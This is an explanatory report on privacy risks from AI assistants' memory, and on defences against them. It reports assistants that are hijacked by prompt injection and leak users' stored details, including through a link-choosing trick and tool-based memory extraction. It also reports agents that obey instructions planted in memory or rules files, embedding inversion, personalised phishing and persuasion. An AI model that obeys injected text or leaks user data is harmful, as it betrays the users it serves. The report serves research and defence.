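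According to *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026), Claude has a searchable history and a summary of recent conversations. Once a day, the software condenses those conversations into a few paragraphs, which Claude receives at the start of every new conversation. ChatGPT saves individual facts to a list that the user can review and delete.

How the profile is stored affects what an attacker has to do. A summary is already in the model's input when the assistant opens a hostile page. A history or database holds far more, but the attacker must get the assistant to retrieve the right notes.

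### What people confide

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what ChatGPT's memories of real users contain. The 80 participants, regular ChatGPT users mostly from Europe and the United States, requested copies of their data under European data protection law and donated them to the study. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them, an average of about 32 per person.

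ChatGPT saved 96% of the memories without being asked, although the researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the law defines it, and 7% contained data in specially protected categories such as health. OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks, yet ChatGPT held health information about 35% of the participants.

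About 52% of the memories described a state of mind, such as a goal, a belief or a fear of failure in career decisions. A language model sorted the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on the personal-data categories, so these percentages are approximate.

Users who check the list of saved memories may see only part of what the assistant holds. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal facts each and mentioned the facts in ordinary conversations with each assistant, without asking it to remember them. They gave the facts unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. Then they deleted the chat histories, read the saved memories and asked the assistants about each fact.

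ChatGPT's visible memories contained 33 of the 83 facts, but it disclosed 59 when questioned. Gemini and Copilot displayed none but disclosed 25 and 29, respectively. Claude stored the least, and its visible memories matched what it disclosed. The researchers couldn't see inside the systems, so they can't say where the unlisted facts were.

Users can accidentally add to their profile by pasting text into a conversation. When the test facts appeared in pasted documents that happened to contain phrases like "remember this", the share that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. Claude stored no identifiers, such as email addresses and legal names, from ordinary conversations, but it stored half of them from the pasted text.

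### The Memory Heist

In July 2026, Paul showed how a website could make Claude reveal the information it held about him. He used the chat assistant with its standard web tools and default settings.

Claude's tool for opening web pages can only read them, but each request still sends the page's address to the site's server, and that address can carry information. If an assistant opened an address ending in its user's name, the site's owner could read the name in the server's log.

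Anthropic had anticipated this. The tool would open an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page Claude had already opened linked to it. When Paul asked Claude to put his name into an address, the tool blocked the request.

The rule about links left a gap, because a site's owner decides which links its pages contain. If a page has several links, the owner learns something from which one the AI system follows. A long enough series of these choices can spell out a word, even though the rules allowed every address in the series.

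Paul still had to persuade Claude to take part, and it was suspicious of his simpler attempts, including a fake loyalty scheme. The version that worked looked like a coffee shop's website behind a well-known internet company's security check, which asked AI assistants to identify their users. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, notes that the site showed this page only to Claude's browsing tool, so a person who opened the same address wouldn't have seen it.

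Claude sent an attacker Paul's name, employer and home town, while its reply in the chat looked normal. It had inferred the home town from another memory, so the attacker received a conclusion as well as stored facts, without having to run a model on Paul's data. Websites often ask for a person's home town as a security question.

Paul describes a successful attack on his own account, which shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work on other people. Anthropic told him it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no reward. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has opened. The change blocks this way of sending data out, even if a page's text persuades the model to try it.

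Researchers have found similar weaknesses in ChatGPT. In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, Yang, Na and Choi (2026) got it to send an invented user's birthday from its memory to an outside server. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the security company Check Point passed a victim's Gmail data from one ChatGPT account to another through an internal service that both accounts could reach. OpenAI has since closed that route.

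An attacker doesn't need a trick with web addresses if the assistant can send email. Jarin and colleagues tested this on Gemini, the only one of the five assistants in their study that would send an email on its own. They counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in the email but not in the current conversation, so it could only have come from memory. Gemini leaked the fact in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once, including a home address and a mother's maiden name. Identifiers leaked only about 10% of the time, so the safeguards seem to focus on them and protect health and family matters less.

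### Emptying the memory through a tool

The Memory Heist obtained three facts, while Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, tried to extract an agent's entire memory. Memory services usually keep each user's notes separate, so one customer can't query another's. Gao's team attacked through a tool that the victim's own agent uses, such as a weather service, where this separation doesn't apply.

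When an agent calls a tool, it may include details from memory, such as a health condition in a request for a medical appointment. The tool's reply also affects what the agent retrieves next, because the software searches the memory for notes related to the latest text. A malicious weather service could return text about diabetes to make the agent retrieve the user's notes on diabetes. If the service can also make the agent send back what it retrieves, it can collect the user's notes on one subject after another.

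The researchers filled a test agent's memory with 200 records from online medical consultations. After 200 user requests that called the malicious tool, the attacker had 80.0% of the records. The best of three older extraction methods, adapted to work through a tool, got 30.0%. Those methods combined the instruction to leak with the text that steered the search, so the instruction kept biasing the search towards the same records. The new attack gives the instruction once, and it stays in the conversation.

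Most users would call such a tool only occasionally, and agent software typically allows 5 to 20 tool calls per request. To get around these limits, the attack leaves an instruction in the agent's memory that restarts the extraction during later, unrelated requests. With 20 calls by the user, the attacker got 47.0% of the records. In another test, the user called the tool once and then asked 200 everyday questions in new conversations, and an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 77.5% of its records.

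The researchers built these agents themselves, using models that are no longer the strongest, and did not attack real users of a commercial assistant. One of the memory systems they tested summarises notes and filters what it retrieves, which reduced the yield with unlimited calls from 80.0% to 55.0%. If the user signs in to the tool, the attacker can link the records to an account without having to deanonymise them.

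### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker can use embedding inversion to reconstruct text from its embedding, the list of numbers a model produces to represent it. A company that deletes its users' notes and stores only the embeddings may therefore still expose what they wrote. The attacker needs a copy of the stored embeddings and access to the model that produced them, which is often a commercial service open to anyone.

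The attacker guesses the text and checks each guess against the stolen embedding. Suppose an attacker has stolen the list (0.7, 0.2, 0.3), one of the three-number embeddings from the start of this report. The attacker first guesses "dog", which the embedding model turns into (0.8, 0.1, 0.3). The first number is 0.1 too high and the second is 0.1 too low, so the attacker tries related words and finds that "puppy" gives exactly the stolen list.

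To reconstruct whole sentences from their embeddings, an attacker runs millions of texts through the embedding model and trains a neural network to turn each embedding back into its text. A second network learns to correct the first network's guess, using the guess, its embedding and the target embedding. The attacker repeats the correction until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the target.

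In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes (*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*) tested this attack on commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Mistral and on GTR-base, an older open model. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of the note "Has had asthma since childhood and takes an inhaler twice a day". The table shows the share of 800 texts of each kind that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

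| Type of text | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General prompts | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased general prompts | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Computer code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health-related figure is based on prompts that contained words like "symptom" or "doctor", not on medical records. Many of the prompts may have followed common patterns that are easy to guess, such as "What are the symptoms of…". Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack without the embeddings, so some of the exact matches may come from the networks' familiarity with common questions. They also trained each network only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

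The reconstructions that weren't exact were often close. The average score for similarity in meaning was above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose and every model. The researchers didn't check whether the names, numbers or diagnoses in the reconstructions were correct, and a reconstruction that replaces "asthma" with "eczema" could still score well.

Training the two networks for OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five specialised processors, which a determined criminal could rent. The attacker can then use the trained networks on any stolen database of embeddings from that model. With more computation, the attack might recover more. Morris and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts in their best setting, although with different data and models.

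### Inferring the profile from an agent's choices

An attacker can learn about a user from what an AI agent does, even without stealing anything, planting an instruction or asking about the user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) introduces an attack called UMPeek, which infers an agent's user model from the agent's ordinary answers and actions. In the paper, a user model is the information, whether text or numbers, that an agent uses to personalise its decisions.

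The attacker is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a colleague or a booking service. Suppose the attacker asks the agent to suggest a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the agent recommends vegetarian places and no steakhouses. The user's profile may include a vegetarian diet, or the agent may have picked those places because they were nearby or popular.

UMPeek next repeats the request. If the agent chooses vegetarian restaurants again, the choice wasn't a fluke, but it may still depend on something about restaurants. The attack therefore asks the agent to arrange catering, again without mentioning food preferences. A vegetarian menu supports the explanation, while a meat-heavy one contradicts it. If the attacker had asked for meat, the menu would have reflected the request rather than the user model.

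A rough calculation shows why changing the task helps. Suppose 10% of users are vegetarian, and an agent makes a vegetarian choice for 95% of them and for 20% of everyone else. After one vegetarian choice, the probability that the user is vegetarian is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 35%

A second such choice, in a task without the incidental features that might explain the first, raises the probability to 71%, and a third raises it to 92%. Repeating the same request adds less evidence, because whatever misled the attacker the first time may do so again.

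UMPeek uses a simpler rule than this calculation. It accepts a claim only if it can tie the claim to a visible choice and no later choice contradicts it. A claim that rests on a recommendation also needs further support. In the example, UMPeek would conclude that the user model lists a vegetarian diet, but it would conclude nothing about the user's health or ethics.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on almost 49,000 cases, using four sets of personalised tasks and three memory systems. They scored the recovered claims with a measure that combines precision and recall:

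F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

UMPeek scored 0.619, while the strongest of seven rival attacks scored 0.100. Some rivals were designed to extract stored text, but there was none to extract. Others used attribute inference and made plausible guesses that often weren't in the user model.

UMPeek's advantage comes mainly from choosing its questions well. On a smaller set of cases, it scored 0.651 with about 15 follow-up requests, compared with 0.281 when it used the same list of about 15 for every user.

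The researchers then ran the test on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, a company that sells memory for AI agents, allowing only three requests per user. UMPeek averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best rival. Each service had only 20 invented users, and the difference on Google's could be due to chance. The researchers chose facts they knew the services had retained, so the scores don't measure how much of a real person's history would leak.

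### Why deleting the source text isn't enough

A user might write, "My doctor told me to give up meat after the scan." If the system saves "prefers vegetarian food" and deletes the message, an attacker who gets the agent to repeat its stored text won't learn about the scan. But the agent still uses the saved preference to pick restaurants, and UMPeek can still find that preference.

Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers replaced conversations with summaries of key facts. Attackers then extracted 64% to 76% fewer of the random strings researchers had planted in the conversations, while personalisation worked almost as well as before. A summary can easily leave out random strings because they don't help the assistant serve the user, but a good summary keeps the user's preferences, constraints and habits because they do.

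Filtering the agent's answers doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tested two defences that check each answer for private information, but a vegetarian menu can reveal something about the user without containing anything that looks private. Compared with having no defence, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much after 16 follow-ups with one defence and 90% as much with the other. A third defence compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without the user model, and withholds choices that reveal too much. It reduced UMPeek's average score to 0.187, but the agent also did worse at its tasks. No setting both eliminated the leak and kept the full benefit of personalisation.

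To remove the leak, the system has to delete the user model as well as the messages, or stop using it. Users may not be able to force this. In their audit, Jarin and colleagues deleted the chat histories and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked about the facts again. ChatGPT still gave the right answer to 26.7% of the direct questions, compared with 35.0% after they deleted only the chat histories. Copilot's figure fell from 24.8% to 23.8%. Gemini disclosed nothing in this test, and Claude gave the right answer 0.6% of the time.

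The results differed for facts from pasted documents. After deletion, Copilot's figure fell from 33.3% to 1.9%, while Gemini's was 7.9% and Claude's 5.0%. Deletion may also take longer than two days to reach every copy. The companies don't publish the details of their memory systems, so an outsider can't tell whether a fact survived in a backup, a summary or something the system derived from it.

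### Planting false memories

An attacker can also write to a profile. Microsoft (2026) reported in February finding many real attempts to do this through links that open an AI assistant with a request already filled in. In its illustrative example, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and the button's link also tells the assistant to remember one cloud provider as the best. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare providers. The assistant recommends that provider, and the company signs a contract with it worth millions.

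This works only if the assistant saves the false memory, retrieves it later and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage separately in *Hidden in Memory*. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings, then measured how often models saved false preferences about the user. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. When the false memory was meant to make an agent act, for example by uploading files to the attacker, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%.

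Success in the later stages depends on what the user talks about. When the new conversation was related to a false preference, the software retrieved the memory at least 90% of the time, and the models' answers reflected it in 42% to 85% of those cases. For GPT-5.5, multiplying the success rates of the three stages (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54) gives about 50%. From start to finish, the attack succeeded 41.0% to 73.9% of the time for preferences and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions, depending on the model. It almost never succeeded in unrelated conversations, but this doesn't hinder an attacker who wants to influence a purchase, since the false memory matters only when the user asks about that kind of product.

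Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks that had worked in the laboratory by hand on the assistants' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and the Chinese assistant Kimi did so in 22. These rates would be lower for attacks not already known to work.

As with other prompt injections, instructions to ignore such text worked for some models and failed for others. One set of carefully tuned instructions stopped every attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false preferences to 6.2%, but an adaptive attack raised that rate again, to 64.6%.

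An attacker can also use a false memory to collect data. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes an attack that arrives in an email and does nothing until the user discusses a subject such as money, health or identity. The agent then sends the user's information to the attacker. One email can therefore expose details that the user tells the assistant only after the email arrives.

A test that examines each step separately can miss an attack on an AI agent's memory, because the agent may not misbehave until long after its memory was changed. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, an article by one of the researchers involved, describes 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some agents behaved normally for much of the interaction. Attacks that changed the memory gradually, or waited for a trigger, were especially hard to detect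 early.

Existing memories give an AI system some protection against false ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested false memories in systems that already held about 50 conversations. The attacks had less effect than in empty memories because the false notes had to compete with genuine ones for retrieval, but they still took effect in about 45% of the test runs on one system, Memora.

Some agents also resist writing false memories. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Code and Codex, two programming agents that keep their long-term instructions in text files, and found it difficult to make the agents overwrite these files through outside content. But users often copy such files from public websites, so a harmful instruction can get in without the agent writing it.

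The researchers therefore planted instructions in the files themselves and ran each test ten times. When the instruction was to recommend a particular credit card, GPT-5.5 followed it every time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. When it was to install an outdated software package with known security flaws, Opus 4.7 followed it in nine of the ten runs.

Opus 4.7 recognised the credit card instruction as a likely attack, but it usually asked the user whether to delete it instead of deleting it itself. In a longer test with several sessions, the instruction was still in the file at the end of nine runs out of ten. If the user doesn't respond and later switches to a cheaper model, that model will read the same file and may obey the instruction.

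## Does knowing a person make it easier to deceive, persuade or control them?

Most of the harm from a profile comes from using it, whether an attacker steals it from an assistant or builds it from old posts. A campaigner might use it to change the person's mind, a fraudster to get a click or a payment, and a government to watch the person or act against them. In large trials, personal data has added little to AI persuasion on average, but it has made phishing emails noticeably more effective. Intelligence agencies work in secret, so the evidence on surveillance comes mostly from public statements, leaks and press reports.

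### Debates with and without personal data

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate questions online, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the 600 debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

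The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with personal data than against a human without it. (The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) So when the two opponents differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4% of cases.

This figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of giving it personal data. GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the data therefore multiplied the odds by a further 1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49, an increase of about 49%. Salvi and colleagues originally called that increase statistically significant, but they reported a calculation error in their *Author Correction* (2026). The plausible range is from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher, so the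 data may have made no difference. Human debaters did not measurably benefit from seeing the same data.

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to change their view on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Without personal data, the models moved opinions by 8.5 points compared with a control group. Personal data added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64.

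Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using the data. One added the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it to the model's input. Another fine-tuned the model on conversations that included this information and nine further facts, such as age and party. In the third, a separate model used all the data to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. None added more than one point in any experiment.

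In a small experiment, GPT-4o-mini seemed less persuasive when it had personal data about the people it debated. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had 33 people take part in six interactions each, four of them debates with the model. It moved people's opinions toward its side in 42.7% of debates when it had no special instructions, and in 34.0% when it was given their age, gender, profession, education, country and personality scores. Each figure could be off by about 17 points, so the drop may be due to chance.

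Two reports from 2026 also found no benefit from personalisation. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a trial with 407 people, an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario about which nobody had prior opinions. The neutral assistant, which didn't tailor its arguments, was the most persuasive. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which neither highly customised messages nor long conversations tempered people's political views more than a single basic argument. The finding on conversations conflicts with the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

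### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation may be how many facts the model could use. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most successful instruction told the model to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this instruction, and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The gain from personal data was therefore roughly equal to the gain associated with one or two more claims.

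Salvi and colleagues, by contrast, told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. A debater with so little space can't present much evidence, so choosing the argument that suits the listener may matter more. This is a guess, because neither experiment varied the length of the arguments and the personal data together.

The debates run by Timm and colleagues also suggest that evidence accounted for much of the persuasion. The model with personal data spent much of its replies sympathising with people and restating their opinions, which left less room for evidence. A version that used the personal data to choose invented statistics did best, changing minds in 51% of debates, compared with 43.5% for invented statistics alone. But that version also had three AI agents discuss each reply privately before answering, which may explain the improvement.

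Making more factual claims doesn't make persuasion more honest. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An unscrupulous propagandist may gain more from a model that makes many claims, some of them false, than from a file on each voter.

The type of personal data may matter too. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), found that messages GPT-4 tailored to people's attributes were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that the best argument on an issue may be the best for nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may misjudge what small demographic groups believe. The second explanation fits the finding that digital twins with only demographic data were barely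 more accurate than guessing the most common answer.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study personalised persuasion, warned that that result doesn't prove AI can't make tailoring work. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, noting that they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, an article on Teeny and Matz's work, reports that individualised messages generally outperform generic ones, but that studies differ in whether they target demographics, personality or morals. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, suggests that the kind of decision and the contents of the profile may explain part of the disagreement.

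There is also less evidence than the number of papers suggests. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* explicitly used personalisation. The models in the three debate and conversation experiments had at most a person's demographics, personality scores and stated opinion. An attacker with access to an AI assistant's memory of someone might know about a recent bereavement or a fear of losing a job, and these experiments don't show how much that would help.

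### From opinions to actions

Campaigners often want people to act rather than to agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Those who heard the appeal were more likely to sign than those who talked to an AI about a neutral subject, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

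The models and instructions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. Of eight strategies, providing lots of information was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The researchers warn that comparisons based on opinions, including those between personalised and generic messages, may therefore give misleading results about behaviour.

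Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A profile may therefore be more useful for deciding whom to contact than what to tell them. A campaigner who could infer from strangers' posts which of them already agree could concentrate on getting those people to act, even if they all received the same message.

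The participants in these studies were paid to take part, but most real targets can end the conversation. The UK AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it is uncertain to what extent people would hold such long, fact-filled conversations voluntarily.

### Phishing with personal details

A phishing message impersonates someone trustworthy so that the recipient will click a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. A fraudster's task is easier than a campaigner's because it requires only a moment's trust, not a change of opinion.

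Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 people, mostly students and others connected to universities, and recorded who clicked the link. An ordinary phishing email got clicks from 12% of recipients. Emails written by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got 54%, and AI emails with some human help got 56%. The AI had first searched the web for each person, and it produced an accurate profile 88% of the time.

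The result doesn't show that AI writes phishing emails as well as an expert. Each group had about 25 people, so a rate of 54% could easily be off by 20 points. The tasks also differed. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the trial, the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they probably clicked more readily than people who weren't expecting such emails.

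A much larger trial found lower rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 people at one university as part of its security training. For the personalised AI emails, software searched the web for each person's email address, and small models running on the researchers' own computers wrote a profile and a message. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked, including separate figures for those with little, some or a lot of public information about them.

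| Type of email | Everyone | Little information | Some information | A lot of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | 3.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | 7.6% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | 12.7% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | – | – | – |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. The first column supports this, but the groups it compares differ. Most recipients of the generic emails seem to have been people for whom the search had found nothing useful, and they clicked only 3% to 4% of the time. Among people with little or some public information, personalised AI emails had about 1.7 times the click rate of generic AI emails. Among those with a lot, the two rates were nearly equal. These comparisons are rough, because apparently few people in each of the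 three information groups received the generic emails.

Other features of the trial probably lowered the click rates. *AI Goes Phishing*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, points out that the models were simple and that the staff had received security training. A briefing the week before had told them to delete suspicious emails. Czybik and colleagues consider the profiles the main weakness of their emails, and stronger models might write better profiles.

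More information about the recipient did not make the AI emails more effective. With more material, the models paraphrased more and kept slightly fewer details from the profile. People with a large public presence may also be more wary, perhaps because they receive more unwanted email. The emails that people personalised by hand did much better than the AI ones, although there were only 99 of them.

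Clicks show only that the first step of a fraud worked. Neither trial measured how many people would have gone on to enter a password or send money.

### When a detail helps and when it hurts

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write emails to 180 American workers at four levels of personal detail. The first level used only the person's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project. The participants, who knew that the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

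Each extra level of detail raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, so the odds were about 2.1 times (1.28³) as high at the fourth level as at the first. As the detail increased, more of the participants who said they wouldn't click chose to delete the email, and fewer chose to report it. If people behave this way at work, employers will get fewer warnings about the most carefully targeted attacks.

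Details helped when they matched the person's job and routine. Participants became suspicious when details were wrong, vague or out of place in an email. An error in a profile can therefore expose a fraud, which gives some protection to people whose public information is scarce or misleading. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also found that people were less suspicious of more personalised emails, with a correlation of −0.49 across 35 AI-written messages. Both studies measured people's opinions of emails, not their behaviour in a real inbox.

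Knowing a group's circumstances can be enough to deceive some of its members. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent eight kinds of phishing email to 7,225 undergraduates. A warning about course registration got clicks from 37.3% of recipients, compared with an average of 13.3% across all eight kinds. A fraudster could send that email knowing only that the recipients were students.

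### What automation changes for a fraudster

Czybik and colleagues needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 personalised emails by hand, which got 24 clicks, or one per half hour of work. The AI emails cost less than $0.03 each. At a click rate of 10%, they would cost less than $0.30 per click, and a second computer would double the output. The lower success rate therefore matters little to a fraudster who can write to everyone at an organisation. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

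Filters may not stop such emails. The university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 in the researchers' test. Heiding and colleagues had more success with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 is too few to show that it would rarely flag legitimate email, since a detector that wrongly flagged one in 20 would still have about a 40% chance of flagging none of them.

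### Documented misuse

Crime figures don't show how often criminals use AI to write to people individually. Heiding and colleagues report that phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT was available for only the last part of that period. Francia and colleagues point out that complaints and confirmed breaches measure different things and conclude that nobody can reliably tell from such reports whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

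Czybik and colleagues cite a study by Barracuda Networks, a company that sells security products, which found that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is involved in 66% of data breaches. If that is right, even a small shift from generic to personalised emails would matter a lot. But a security company has to infer how a breach began, and it sees mainly its own customers.

AI developers have another way to observe misuse because they can read what their customers submit. Timm and colleagues describe a 2024 report in which OpenAI documented disinformation campaigns that used its models. The operators generated fake news articles, corrected errors in propaganda and invented online personas. These personas commented on posts by other propaganda accounts to make them look popular. The report did not mention operators using the models to argue with real people, as researchers did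 in the persuasion experiments.

A developer can confirm from its logs which texts a customer requested, but it usually has to infer who the customer works for and may never learn whether the texts changed anyone's mind. The logs also don't cover people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, as Czybik and colleagues did. Timm and colleagues therefore treat the reported cases as a minimum.

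### Surveillance by states

A government can use a profile without persuading or tricking anyone. It has to find people of interest and interpret what they write and do. At the low cost Du and colleagues estimated for AI profiling, an agency could examine far more people than its analysts could.

In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), the campaign group Privacy International tries to establish what intelligence agencies do with AI, focusing on Britain. The group had to rely on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. It concludes that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. It thinks this AI can probably analyse people's sentiments, map their relationships, track and predict their movements, and pick out targets.

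In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, the American and British foreign intelligence services, said that they used AI to summarise material, generate ideas and find important information in large amounts of data. None of these uses has to involve profiling an individual. Spending is evidence of the agencies' capacity, but not of how they use it. In 2025 the British government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years, for technologies that may include AI. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon would host data for Britain's intelligence agencies.

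Immigration policing in the United States is a clear example of AI being used to judge individuals. In early 2025, the government used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts in a programme called "Catch and Revoke", according to press reports cited by Privacy International. It reportedly aimed to revoke the visas of students whom officials saw as supporters of Hamas. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how often the software mistook a joke, a criticism or a shared news story for support.

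A fraudster who gets a detail wrong wastes a phishing email that cost three cents, but a student whom an agency misjudges may have to leave the country. Models predict individuals' opinions only moderately well, and a person can't correct a false inference in a secret file. Privacy International says that when the British government regulates AI, it exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules.

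## How can AI systems be built so that a successful attack does little damage?

An AI agent that reads enough hostile text will eventually obey some of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

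Engineers therefore also limit what the surrounding software lets the model read, change and send, partly through permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it may do there. For example, an assistant that can open a mailbox doesn't also need permission to delete the messages in it.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

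An agent can leak data when it has access to private information, reads text that strangers may have written, and can send information out. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can put instructions in the text the agent reads, telling it to send them the private information.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent that works unsupervised should have at most two of the three abilities. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve what the agent does. Meta defines the last ability more broadly than Willison does, as changing anything or communicating externally, so its rule also covers an agent that could delete files or spend money.

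Suppose a plumber has an assistant that reads new email, searches old mail and files, and sends replies. A stranger's email contains hidden text telling the assistant to find the plumber's latest bank statement and send it to an outside address. Removing any one of these three abilities would stop the theft, but it would also make the assistant less useful.

| What the developer removes | What the hidden text could still do | What the plumber loses |
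|---|---|---|
| Reading mail from strangers | Nothing, unless it arrives through a trusted sender | Summaries of enquiries from new customers |
| Access to old mail and files | Send spam in the plumber's name | Replies that draw on past jobs and prices |
| Sending without approval | Distort a summary or a draft | Instant replies while the plumber is at work |

The plumber's assistant needs to read new enquiries and past prices to be useful, so it makes sense to restrict what it can send. It could write freely to existing customers and save other replies as drafts. Willison also thinks the outgoing channel is generally the easiest of the three to remove. The plumber would still have to watch for false information, such as a claim in a summary that a supplier has changed its bank account.

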